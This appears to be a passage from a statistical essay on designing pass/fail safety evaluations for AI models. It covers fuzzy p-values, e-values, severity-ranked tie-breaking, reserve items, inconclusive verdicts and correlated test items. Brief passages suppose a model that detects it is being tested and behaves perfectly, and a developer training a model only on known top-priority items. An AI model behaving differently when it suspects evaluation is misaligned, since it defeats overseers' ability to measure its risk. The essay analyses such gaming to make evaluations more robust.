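In 2005, Charles Geyer and Glen Meeden proposed that analysts stop the randomised test just before the draw. In the running example, the evaluator would report that a model with three failures has a 0.572 probability of an alarm at the 5% target. Geyer and Meeden called this a fuzzy decision. A reader with a different target can work out the corresponding probability from the fuzzy p-value. The probability of an alarm is zero for targets up to 1.59%, then rises linearly to 0.24 at a target of 3%, 0.74 at 6% and 1 at 7.55%.

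The report depends only on the count and the null hypothesis, so two evaluators who saw the same three failures would publish the same result. It also loses no information, because a reader who wants a random verdict can still generate one from it.

The journal that printed the proposal also printed replies, each titled *Comment*, from Thompson (2005), Gelman (2005), Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2005) and Agresti and Gottard (2005). Thompson was the most enthusiastic. In her field, statistical genetics, the ideal test often depends on something nobody can observe, such as which ancestor a stretch of DNA came from. Researchers usually average over the possibilities, but she preferred to report the whole distribution of p-values, which separates uncertainty about the hidden facts from the evidence those facts would provide.

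Gelman was sympathetic to the idea but expected it to play a smaller role. He imagined analysts using a good approximate method as standard and adding a fuzzy interval to show the range of possibilities.

Brown and colleagues saw no point in reporting fuzzy p-values and confidence intervals. They argued that most statistical models are only roughly correct, so a stated error rate of 5% can only mean "close to 5%", and making the figure exact isn't worth complicating the report. They also thought many users would dislike a p-value that is a distribution rather than a number. In their comparison of confidence intervals for 5 to 20 trials, the fuzzy intervals were longer on average than a modified Wilson interval.

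The weight this objection deserves depends on the evaluation. Brown and colleagues accept that the binomial model sometimes holds very precisely, and an evaluator who picks prompts at random from a large pool and runs each one once, in a fresh session, comes close to meeting its assumptions. The two available error rates, 1.59% and 7.55%, are then too far apart to call both "close to 5%". If someone wrote the 20 items by hand as variations on a few themes, the binomial probabilities may be off by several percentage points, and a tie probability quoted to three decimal places is more precise than the model can justify.

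Agresti and Gottard preferred the mid-p-value because scientists would find it easier to understand. It is certainly easier to quote, but a reader who sees a mid-p-value of 4.57% will probably conclude that the model clearly failed at the 5% level. Reporting the chance of an alarm, 0.572, lets the reader see that the result was nearly as close to a pass as to a fail.

### From rejection probabilities to e-values

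Koning treats the fuzzy decision as a measure of evidence called an e-value. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. It is like the payout from a one-unit bet against the null. If the null is true, the bettor can't expect to make a profit, so a large payout is evidence against the null. Under the null, an e-value reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be above 1.

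Koning points out that any randomised test becomes an e-value if one divides its rejection probability by α. With a 5% target, that means multiplying by 20:

| Failures | Chance of alarm | E-value | Probability if *p* = 5% | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 92.45% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 11.4 | 5.96% | 0.682 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 20 | 1.59% | 0.318 |

The contributions add up to 1, so this is a valid e-value. For models with failure rates below 5%, the average is lower still.

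He reads an e-value of *e* as an alarm at level 1/*e*. Four or more failures give an alarm at the 5% level. Three failures give an alarm at the 1/11.4, or 8.7%, level, so the evaluator can report that instead of making a random draw that raises a 5% alarm with probability 0.572.

The two statements are equivalent if false alarms are penalised according to their level. An alarm at the 1% level makes a stronger claim than one at 5%, so it is a worse mistake if the model is acceptable. Koning sets the penalty for a false alarm at level α to 1/α and requires the average penalty to be no more than 1. A definite alarm at 8.7% has a penalty of 11.4, the same as the expected penalty for a 57.2% chance of an alarm at 5% (0.572 × 20). This penalty keeps the guarantee valid even though the level of the alarm depends on the data.

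The 8.7% is higher than the ordinary p-value of 7.55% because the evaluator has used part of the allowance to make a stronger claim at four or more failures. If the evaluator had planned to treat all counts of three or more failures alike, each would have had an e-value of 13.2, which gives an alarm at the 7.55% level.

The e-value of a result therefore depends on choices the evaluator made beforehand, including the target. Dividing a Neyman-Pearson test by α gives no extra credit beyond the target, so a model that fails all 20 items gets the same e-value, 20, as a model that fails four. Most e-value researchers instead maximise the average logarithm of the e-value under the alternative. In the running example, this gives the likelihood ratio, which is 3.45 for three failures, 16.4 for four and 78 for five. Three failures would then amount to an alarm at only the 29% level. Koning thinks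 the choice should depend on the problem. The Neyman-Pearson version suits an evaluator who needs a fixed amount of evidence from one batch of data, and the logarithmic version suits one who will keep collecting data.

Specialists also disagree about how to read the number. Koning criticises Ramdas and Wang for citing Harold Jeffreys's rule of thumb that an e-value of 3.16 is comparable to a rejection at the 5% level, which Koning would call a rejection at 31.6%. An e-value of 11.4 is considerably stronger evidence than an ordinary 5% rejection under the rule of thumb, but weaker under Koning's reading. An evaluator who publishes "11.4" without saying which reading applies will mislead some readers.

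For a single test with a fixed target, Koning accepts that the e-value only gives the rejection probability a different interpretation. The e-value's practical advantage is that the average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, even if the evaluations overlap. Suppose a model has three failures in one suite and four in another that shares some items with the first. The two e-values average 15.7, which raises an alarm at the 6.4% level.

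### Leaving the verdict to someone else

A report of 0.572 leaves its reader to decide whether to release the model. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee of 70.6% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, which made the randomised test attractive, then no longer holds, because it applies to the rule that draws. If the reader always fails a model when the reported probability is above one half, the result is the mid-p rule, which has a false-alarm rate of 7.55%. If the reader passes every model with a probability below one, the result is the conservative rule, which misses 41.1% of models with a 20% failure rate.

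Discretion brings a further risk when the person deciding works for the developer. Anyone who wants to release a model can find a reason to discount a probability of 0.572, and if this happens every time, reporting the probability has the same effect as setting a pass mark of three. The outcome of a random draw, at least, does not depend on when the developer wants to launch.

But whoever makes the decision can consider things the count leaves out, such as how serious the three failures were and how widely the developer plans to release the model. Gibbons and Pratt observed that the final decision is often practical rather than statistical, and that other considerations may matter more than the p-value. A bare "pass" or "fail" hides that the result was borderline, which is when these considerations matter most. Anthropic already treats its thresholds as one input to a decision by named executives,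 and a reported probability would fit that process better than a coin flip. The probability would be much less useful in an automated gate, where nobody reads the reports.

The case for reporting a borderline result is strongest when a random draw would be hardest to defend, as in the earlier test of whether a failure rate is below 5%. A model that passed all 20 items in that test had a 13.9% chance of a certificate. Dividing 0.139 by the 0.05 significance level gives an e-value of 2.8, which rejects "unsafe" only at the 36% level, so few readers would mistake it for proof of safety.

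## Letting further evidence break the tie

A random draw decides the verdict on a model with three failures without using any further information about the model. An evaluator can usually do better, because they already know which three items the model failed, they may be able to run more items, and often nobody needs a final verdict that day.

### Using which items failed

If a model fails each item independently 5% of the time, each of the 1,140 possible patterns of three failures has the same probability, 0.005227%. The evaluator can therefore replace the tie probability of 0.572 with a list, written before the test, of about 57.2% of the patterns. A model with three failures fails the evaluation if its pattern is on the list. With 652 patterns, the size is

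1.590% + 652 × 0.005227% = 4.998%

and the power is 70.6%, the same as with the random draw. A 653rd pattern would take the size to 5.003%.

An evaluator can specify the list by numbering the items from 1 to 20, writing each pattern with its item numbers in ascending order, and sorting the patterns from 1-2-3 to 18-19-20. The first 652 patterns, which end at 5-12-15, include all 580 patterns with a failure on any of items 1 to 4, and 72 of the patterns whose lowest-numbered failure is item 5. An evaluator who wants a simpler rule could stop at the first 580, so that a model with three failures fails the evaluation only if at least one of them is among the first four items. That rule has a size of 4.62% and a power of 69.3%.

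Habiger and Rudra extend their five-trial example, where a partial list left only one pattern to a random draw. They rank all 32 possible patterns by likelihood ratio, breaking ties arbitrarily. The ranked test has 32 possible p-values, compared with six for a test based only on the number of successes. The second-ranked pattern has a p-value of 6.25%, compared with 18.75% when all patterns with four successes are treated as tied. At their 10% target, the ranked test can reject on the top three patterns without a random draw. Its size is 9.4% and its power is 49.2%, close to the randomised test's 50.8%. A test that rejects only after five successes has a power of 32.8%.

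Ranking the patterns lets anyone with the list and the results reproduce the verdict, and there is no random number to redraw. But the ranking adds no evidence about which failure rate is true. A model that fails items 5, 12 and 15 gets a p-value of 4.998% and fails the evaluation, while one that fails items 5, 12 and 16 gets 5.003% and passes. If the item numbering is arbitrary, deciding the verdict this way is as hard to justify as tossing a coin.

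### Ranking patterns by severity

Habiger and Rudra say that a ranking may be arbitrary or based on prior knowledge or secondary aims. In a safety evaluation, severity is the obvious basis. If the evaluator ranks the items from most to least dangerous, every model that fails three items, including one of the four most dangerous, fails the evaluation. The random draw would pass such a model 43% of the time.

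Severity can also be evidence, if unacceptable models tend to fail on the most dangerous items. Suppose an unacceptable model fails the top four items 50% of the time and the other 16 items 12.5% of the time, for an average of 20%. The list catches this model 80.6% of the time, while the random draw catches it 72.4% of the time.

But the list's false-alarm rate is correct only if the items are exchangeable for a tolerable model. Suppose a tolerable model fails each of the top four items 17% of the time and each of the rest 2% of the time, for an average of 5%. The list then raises a false alarm 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the random draw. Numbering the items at random would restore the balance between patterns, but it would discard the severity ranking and move the random draw to before the test.

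Kim and Agresti (1995), in *Improved Exact Inference About Conditional Association in Three-Way Contingency Tables*, break ties with a different ordering. Among results with the same test statistic, they treat those that are less probable under the null as stronger evidence against it. One of their examples is an experiment on whether immediate penicillin protected rabbits from a lethal infection better than penicillin given an hour and a half later. The rabbits received several different doses, and the test statistic was the total number cured in the immediate group. Three possible tables tied at the observed total, with null probabilities of 2, 9 and 16 in 1,452. The observed table was one of the least probable, so the finer ordering left out the other two and cut the p-value from 2.0% to 0.28%. (One more extreme table, with a probability of 2 in 1,452, counts in both figures.)

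This method keeps the error rate within the target, and Kim and Agresti prefer it to randomisation, which they call unacceptable in practice. It can't help in the running example, because all 1,140 patterns are equally probable under the null and so remain tied. It would help if the evaluator knew that a tolerable model fails some items more often than others, and by how much.

A developer can also exploit a severity list. If it knows which four items come first, it can train the model to refuse those and neglect the rest. A model that never fails the top four but fails each of the other 16 items 20% of the time would set off the alarm 43.4% of the time under the list and 54.3% under the random draw. An evaluator can cheat too, by writing the list after seeing the results. To prevent both, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the list beforehand and keep the list itself secret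 until grading is complete.

Even an honest list uses severity only to break a tie, so a model that fails the two most dangerous items passes, while one that fails the four mildest does not. If some failures are much worse than others, the evaluator should give them more weight in the score, which means choosing a different test statistic and working out its null distribution.

### Running more items only at the boundary

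New items can provide evidence that the first 20 did not. Suppose the evaluator keeps 16 items in reserve and uses them only if a model has exactly three failures. The model then fails the evaluation if it fails any of the 16.

A model with a 5% failure rate fails at least one of 16 items with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56.0%, just under the tie probability of 57.2%. For a model with a 20% failure rate, the probability is 97.2%. The error rates of the whole procedure are therefore

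size = 1.59% + 5.96% × 0.560 = 4.93%

power = 58.9% + 20.5% × 0.972 = 78.8%

The random draw has a power of 70.6%. Among models with exactly three failures, it fails about as many tolerable ones as the reserve items do, but it passes 43% of the unacceptable ones, while the reserve items pass under 3%. A seventeenth reserve item would push the size above 5% and hardly raise the power, since the reserve items can change the result only for models with exactly three failures, which limits the power to 79.4%.

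The extra testing adds few items on average because most models never need it. The average is 0.95 items for a model with a 5% failure rate and 3.3 for a model with a 20% rate. If the evaluator stops the second batch at the first failure, the averages fall to 0.67 and 1.0.

Koning explains why the extra items and the random draw give the same false-alarm rate. An alarm probability between 0 and 1 can serve as the significance level for a second test. Drawing a random number is equivalent to running that second test on "uninformative data", so its power equals its size, as with Kadane's coin, whereas a sensible test on real data has more power than size.

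The proof is short. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, write φ₁ for the alarm probability after the first test and φ₂ for the alarm probability after the second. They require that, whatever φ₁ turns out to be, the second test's false-alarm rate given that result is no higher than φ₁. Averaging over the first test's results under the null then gives

E[φ₂] = E[E[φ₂ | φ₁]] ≤ E[φ₁] ≤ α

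In the running example, φ₁ is 0 for two or fewer failures, 0.572 for three, and 1 for four or more. After three failures, the evaluator may therefore run any further test with a false-alarm rate of 57.2% or less.

The same argument applies to a test that stops early. Suppose the evaluator loses access to the model after ten items, with two failures so far. If the model's failure rate is 5%, the full randomised test would have gone on to raise the alarm with probability 26.6%. Koning and van Meer's result allows the evaluator to use 26.6% as the significance level of another test, such as one on the model's earlier logs, provided the new evidence is independent of the first ten items.

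The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The evaluator must fix the size of the second batch and its pass mark before seeing any of its results. The proof allows the choice to wait until the first batch is complete, but making it at the start leaves less room for manipulation.
- The items must be new. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would fail the original three items again, which would bring the false-alarm rate back to 7.55%.
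- The new items must be independent of the old ones and equally difficult. If a tolerable model failed the reserve items 10% of the time, the size would be 6.4%.
- The developer must not change the model between batches, or the second batch will be testing a different model.

A developer gains less by cheating when further tests break the tie than when a random draw does. If the developer secretly takes the best of three fresh batches of 16, a model with a 20% failure rate passes 8.2% of the time, compared with 81% for the best of three draws.

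The weak point is that some alarms require very little evidence. A model with three failures in the first 20 items and one in the next 16 has failed four of 36. That result is almost equally probable at the two failure rates, with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, but it sets off the alarm because the size stays within the 5% allowance even when it is included. An evaluator who doesn't want to use the whole allowance could require two failures in the second batch. The size then falls to 2.7% and the power is still 76.5%. This version makes fewer errors of both kinds than the random draw.

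### Allowing an inconclusive verdict

The evaluator could also report three failures as inconclusive and decide later what to do. The test then has three outcomes:

| Verdict | Failures in 20 items | Probability if *p* = 5% | Probability if *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 to 2 | 92.45% | 20.6% |
| Inconclusive | 3 | 5.96% | 20.5% |
| Alarm | 4 or more | 1.59% | 58.9% |

An error rate for a three-way test means little until the evaluator has said what happens after an inconclusive verdict. If only final verdicts count, this test has a false-alarm rate of 1.59% and a miss rate of 20.6%, which no pure rule on 20 items can match. If the developer releases inconclusive models while the evaluator investigates, the miss rate is 41.1% until the investigation ends. If the developer holds them back, 7.55% of tolerable models are at least delayed. If the evaluator runs the 16 reserve items,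 the error rates are those of the two-stage test.

Statisticians call tests with a third outcome agnostic. According to *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously* (2018), a tester who can remain undecided can limit both kinds of error at once, which an ordinary test on a fixed sample may be unable to do. With 20 items, the evaluator could pass a model only if it had no failures and raise the alarm only at four or more. A tolerable model, with a 5% failure rate, would then set off the alarm 1.6% of the time, and an unacceptable one, with a 20% rate, would pass 1.2% of the time. But 62.6% of the tolerable models and 40.0% of the unacceptable ones would get no verdict.

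*Interpretable hypothesis tests* (2019) treats remaining undecided as a third type of error. A tester can't see a false alarm or a miss when it happens, but always knows when a test has ended without a decision. This makes the third type easier to correct, which is a good reason to accept more of it in exchange for fewer of the other two. An evaluator should therefore also publish the rate of inconclusive verdicts alongside the other two error rates. Leaving out the models with inconclusive verdicts would make the power in the table look like 74.1% instead of 58.9%.

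In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) builds a three-way verdict into software that checks whether an AI agent still works after a change. The program runs the agent repeatedly and computes a 95% Wilson interval for its success rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above a threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and becomes a pass after 200.

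This rule is demanding in a short test. With a 95% success threshold, which matches the tolerable failure rate in the running example, no model could pass a 20-item test. Up to two failures would be inconclusive, and three or more would be a fail. Even a model with no failures would need 73 items to pass.

Bhardwaj's paper defines α as a limit on failing an agent that meets the threshold, and β as a limit on passing one that does not. But its theorem about passes uses α to limit wrongful passes, and the verdict rule does not use β. The limits on wrongful passes and wrongful failures therefore come from the same interval, and the rule does not limit how often the verdict is inconclusive.

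The more tests an evaluation combines, the more likely it is to produce at least one inconclusive result. In Bhardwaj's scheme, a set of tests passes only if every test passes. Suppose a developer runs 50 independent tests of 20 items each, and a test is inconclusive if it has exactly three failures. A good model with a 5% failure rate would have a 95% chance of at least one inconclusive test, so the developer would need a plan for resolving these results.

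### What happens in the middle zone

Anthropic used a middle zone of 0.50 to 0.80 for the two long virology tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above it on both, with 0.845 and 0.912. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic kept the same zones and reported that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 0.79 on the first task, just inside the middle zone, and 0.91 on the second, well above it.

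It made little difference which side of 80% the first score fell on, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 under its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections that a score above 80% pointed towards. Similarly, the Sonnet 4.6 card describes a "gray zone" in which it was hard to rule out the more advanced capability in automated AI research, but Anthropic already had the corresponding protections in place. When a developer applies the stricter safeguards to borderline models, a borderline result needs neither a random draw nor an urgent second test.

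Further evidence doesn't always resolve an inconclusive result. In a post on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic sought more evidence, including from a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

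The reserve items avoid this problem because they measure the same failure rate as the first batch, and testing on them always produces a verdict. Anthropic's uncertainty was partly about what the scores meant for real-world risk, and more items of the same kind would not have settled that. An evaluator who allows inconclusive verdicts should therefore set a deadline and say in advance which verdict applies if the question is still open by then.

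Anthropic has since moved away from the three zones. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out, and keeps only the 0.80 benchmark for the virology tasks. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on those tasks.

### Comparing the cost

The pure test on 28 items is the simplest competitor, because it uses almost all of the 5% allowance without a random draw. The comparison is closer if the evaluator also runs the reserve items for models with two failures. Suppose a model with two or three failures in the first 20 items takes the 16 reserve items, and fails the evaluation if it has five or more failures across all 36 items. A model with four or more failures in the first 20 still fails immediately.

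| Procedure | Average items if *p* = 5% | Average items if *p* = 20% | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, alarm at 4 | 20 | 20 | 1.59% | 58.9% |
| 20 items, random draw at 3 | 20 | 20 | 5.00% | 70.6% |
| 20 items, list of 652 patterns | 20 | 20 | 4.998% | 70.6% |
| 16 more items at 3 failures, alarm at any failure | 21.0 | 23.3 | 4.93% | 78.8% |
| 16 more items at 3 failures, alarm at 2 more | 21.0 | 23.3 | 2.72% | 76.5% |
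| 16 more items at 2 or 3 failures, alarm at 5 in total | 24.0 | 25.5 | 3.53% | 85.4% |
| 28 items, alarm at 4 | 28 | 28 | 4.91% | 84.0% |

The procedure that reaches 85.4% power has lower error rates of both kinds than the 28-item test and uses fewer items on average. But it needs a stock of 36 items, and some models must be run on all of them. If writing the items is the main expense and running them costs little, the evaluator might as well run all 36 on every model and raise the alarm at five or more failures, which gives a size of 3.2% and a power of 87.3%.

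Running costs are often low enough for that. Bhardwaj puts a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 36 runs would cost at most $540. The savings from a second batch matter more when each item takes hours of a specialist's time, or when an automated gate tests hundreds of versions of a model. With specialists, though, the 28-item test lets everyone finish in one session, whereas a second batch might mean recruiting them again.

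## When test items are not independent

Every error rate so far depends on the assumption that item outcomes are independent. Test writers often break this assumption, for example by writing several versions of the same harmful request. The Neyman-Pearson lemma still holds without independence, but the binomial formula used to calculate the boundary count of three and the tie probability of 0.572 does not.

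The failure count may also no longer be the best summary of the results. Suppose the 20 items come from five templates with four variants each, and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.5. Four failures in a single template are then only 1.3 times as probable for an unacceptable model as for a tolerable one, because they may reflect one weakness tested four times. One failure in each of four templates is 54 times as probable. A rule based on the failure count treats these two results alike, which would be correct if the items were independent, because both results would then have a likelihood ratio of 16.4.

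### The same rule on dependent items

Suppose the evaluator keeps the randomised rule from the running example. A tolerable model still fails each item 5% of the time and an unacceptable model 20% of the time. The only change is that outcomes on different items are no longer independent.

If the four variants of each template always give the same result, the number of failures can only be 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20. A single failed template sets off the alarm, so a tolerable model triggers it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%. The random draw never takes place, because no model can fail exactly three items. If the test instead consists of ten pairs of identical items, the number of failures is always even, and the alarm goes off when two or more pairs fail. The false-alarm rate is then 8.6%, again without a draw.

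When items are more weakly linked, we need a model of how their outcomes vary together. The usual model for counts is the beta-binomial distribution. It draws a failure rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and the items then fail independently at that rate. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how much the rate varies between draws. For a tolerable model with ρ = 0.1, the rate averages 5%, but it is below 1% in about 36% of draws and above 20% in about 5%. After one failure, the chance that another given item also fails rises from 5% to 14.5%.

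If all 20 items share a correlation of 0.1, the rule's false-alarm rate is 11.5%:

| Items | Chance of 4 or more failures (*p* = 5%) | Chance of exactly 3 (*p* = 5%) | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent items | 1.6% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 70.6% |
| Ten identical pairs | 8.6% | 0 | 8.6% | 62.4% |
| Shared correlation of 0.1 | 8.3% | 5.6% | 11.5% | 56.8% |
| Five templates of four identical variants | 22.6% | 0 | 22.6% | 67.2% |

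The random draw is meant to use up 3.4 points of unused false-alarm allowance. A correlation of 0.1 between items raises the false-alarm rate by 6.5 points, almost twice as much, and also lowers the power. An evaluator who isn't sure that the items are independent therefore has little reason to calculate a tie probability to three decimal places.

The unused allowance also protects the pure rule against some dependence. That rule, which raises the alarm at four failures, stays within the 5% ceiling until the shared correlation reaches about 0.035. The randomised rule is already at the ceiling when items are independent, so any positive correlation pushes it over.

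Dependence does more damage when the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe. The earlier 59-item test certifies a model at the 5% limit 4.85% of the time if the items are independent, but 39% of the time if they share a correlation of 0.1. A test of 60 items made from 12 templates, with five identical variants of each, certifies such a model 54% of the time. Kaur points out that positive correlation always makes a clean run more likely, which makes a certificate easier to get.

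### Unequal difficulty

Items can differ in difficulty and still be independent. Suppose a tolerable model never fails ten of the items and fails each of the other ten 10% of the time, for an average failure rate of 5%. The binomial formula for 20 equally difficult items is wrong here too, but the false-alarm rate falls slightly, to 4.6%.

Wassily Hoeffding's *On the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials* (1955) explains why. *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) describes the binomial as the most spread out of all counts from independent trials with the same expected total. It therefore gives counts well above that total a higher probability than the others do.

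If one item never fails and another fails 10% of the time, changing both rates to 5% keeps the expected number of failures the same but lowers the chance of exactly one failure from 10% to 9.5%. The chances of no failures and of two failures each rise by 0.25 percentage points. Going from one failure to two brings the total up to three if the other 18 items produced exactly one failure, while going from one to none takes it below three if they produced exactly two. A tolerable model averages about one failure, so the other items are more likely to produce one failure than two, and the change raises the chance of three or more failures in total. Repeating the step on other pairs brings every item closer to 5%, and this chance keeps rising until it reaches the binomial value. The same argument works for totals of four or more, so the randomised rule, which mixes these two tails, can't fail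 a tolerable model more than 5% of the time.

Unequal difficulty can also improve the power. If an unacceptable model never fails ten items and fails the other ten 40% of the time, the rule rejects it 74.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% when all items are equally hard. The failure count varies less in both cases, which helps separate the two models.

This protection requires that the items be independent and that the 5% be the model's average failure rate on these particular items. If the evaluator instead draws each item at random from a large pool of mixed difficulty, every draw has the same chance of producing a failure and the binomial formula is exact.

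### Shared templates and scenarios

How far a real test departs from independence depends on how its items are written. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. For the one small model that Qiu tested, the correlation between versions of a template was about 0.74. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten versions of each of ten templates. A 95% confidence interval calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

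*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has even more repetition. Its authors built about 45 questions from each maintenance rule, and across 30 models the correlation between questions from the same rule ranged from 0.87 to 0.91. To convert this into a loss of information, they used the design effect, a standard quantity from survey sampling. For groups of *m* items it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

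and dividing the number of items by it gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. The design effect here was about 40, so the whole benchmark was worth about 130 independent questions. Allowing for this widened a typical confidence interval from 1.2 points on either side of the score to 7.5, and three leading models could no longer be told apart.

The table applies correlations of this kind to the running example, with five templates of four variants:

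| Correlation within a template | Size, alarm at 4 | Size, random draw at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 13.7% |
| 0.74 | 14.7% | 17.7% |
| 1 | 22.6% | 22.6% |

At a correlation of 0.74, replacing the random draw with the pure rule removes only three of the nearly 13 excess points.

Items that only share a setting can be much less alike than copies of the same item. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu found a median correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same project, across 129 AI systems. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Part of the correlation arose because some projects have harder tasks than others, and it fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for difficulty.

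Small correlations matter more in large groups. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, has 14 subjects with an average of about 859 questions each, so a correlation of 0.01 within subjects would give a design effect of 9.6. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the MMLU-Pro questions in several ways. Random groups had a correlation of about zero, as expected. Grouping by difficulty gave a median correlation of 0.019, and the test could then not separate any of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten.

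A correlation within difficulty bands doesn't always make the score less reliable. Qiu showed this on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems in 35 combinations of subject and level. When each simulated test used problems from only 12 randomly chosen combinations, scores varied widely and the design effect predicted the variation fairly well. When every test had the same mix of combinations, ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. Hoeffding's theorem covers a similar case, where the items differ but the mix is fixed. Groups add uncertainty when the evaluator samples only a few of them and wants to draw conclusions about the rest.

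Some evaluations have almost no dependence of this kind. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, where people write their own prompts and compare two models' answers. Hardly any prompts are reused, so allowing for correlation within prompts left the typical standard error unchanged.

### Causes that affect every item

Using the same grader for all 20 items can make their outcomes dependent. If an AI grader is too lenient towards one model's way of phrasing a partial refusal, it will make the same mistake wherever that phrasing appears. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the sources of variation in AI graders' scores and finds that only adding graders, not items, can reduce the variation caused by a grader's treatment of a particular system.

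In the beta-binomial model, the design effect for *n* items in a single group is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, so the number of equivalent independent items can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 20 items are equivalent to 6.9 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to ten. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 37.6% of unacceptable models with 20 such items, and only about 45% with an unlimited number.

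Repeated ratings from one grader cannot replace ratings from different graders. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each answer from the same AI model. On one benchmark, the correlations between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

The model under test can also be a shared cause. Suppose that on 30% of occasions an unacceptable model works out that it is being tested and then behaves perfectly on all 20 items. The randomised rule catches it 49% of the time instead of 71%, and no number of extra items can raise that above 70%. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, that strategy affects every source of evidence, so the combined value of the sources is less than the sum of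 their separate values.

Human testers create dependence when they adapt. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial by Kaur's definition. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no knowledge from the first. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their evidence is to count each attack as a trial.

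### Repeated runs of the same item

Running an item again gives new information only if the model's behaviour varies from run to run. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, ran each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times per model. It used a temperature of zero, which minimises randomness in a model's responses, so each model behaved almost identically from run to run. Treating the 6,750 results for each model as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

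The programming test that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.5 had 45 tasks and averaged the pass rate over ten trials, giving 450 outcomes. If repeated runs of a task had a correlation of 0.5, those outcomes would be worth 82 independent ones. If every run of a task gave the same result, they would be worth 45. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred runs of each task would be worth only 89 independent outcomes, because the number of tasks limits the total.

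The difference could easily change a verdict. A model that solves 45% of such tasks in the long run is below Anthropic's 50% mark. It would exceed that mark about 1.5% of the time if the 450 outcomes were independent, but about 18% of the time if the correlation between runs were 0.5.

Whether this matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so repeated runs are independent trials with unequal success rates, and the binomial formula is conservative by Hoeffding's theorem. For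 generalised accuracy, the choice of tasks is also a source of chance, and all runs of the same task share it.

Anthropic needed the wider quantity because its capability threshold concerned whether the model could reliably complete most tasks that would take one of the company's entry-level software engineers two to eight hours, not whether it could solve these 45.

Repeating questions can be much more informative on one test than on another with the same average score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication by Keller and colleagues, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set asked about simple data tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Models were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question on the table set than on the logic set, but their performance varied more between questions.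 Extra runs would therefore add less information on the table set, where new questions would be a better use of the budget.

Reports of safety tests don't always make clear which unit they count. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and scored all 1,640. This result gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate of harmful responses from the published figures. In one of the four cases, about half the sampled responses were harmful.

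### Counting templates instead of items

The simplest repair is to count whatever is independent. If the four variants of each template always agree, the 20-item test is really a five-item test. A tolerable model fails two or more of the five templates 2.26% of the time and exactly one 20.4% of the time. The randomised rule should therefore always raise the alarm at two or more failed templates, and at one with probability

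γ = (0.0500 − 0.0226) / 0.2036 = 0.135

This restores the false-alarm rate to 5%, but the power falls to 32%:

| Test | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Five templates | 5.0% | 31.8% |
| Ten templates | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Twenty templates | 5.0% | 70.6% |

With five templates, the original rule caught 67.2% of unacceptable models only because it also failed 22.6% of tolerable ones. The 15 duplicate items added no evidence, so an evaluator needs to write 20 distinct items to get the power of a 20-item test.

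Near-duplicates are almost as unhelpful. Qiu calculates that using ten versions of each GSM-Symbolic template instead of five would reduce the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. A team that can run only 100 problems should therefore spread them over as many templates as possible.

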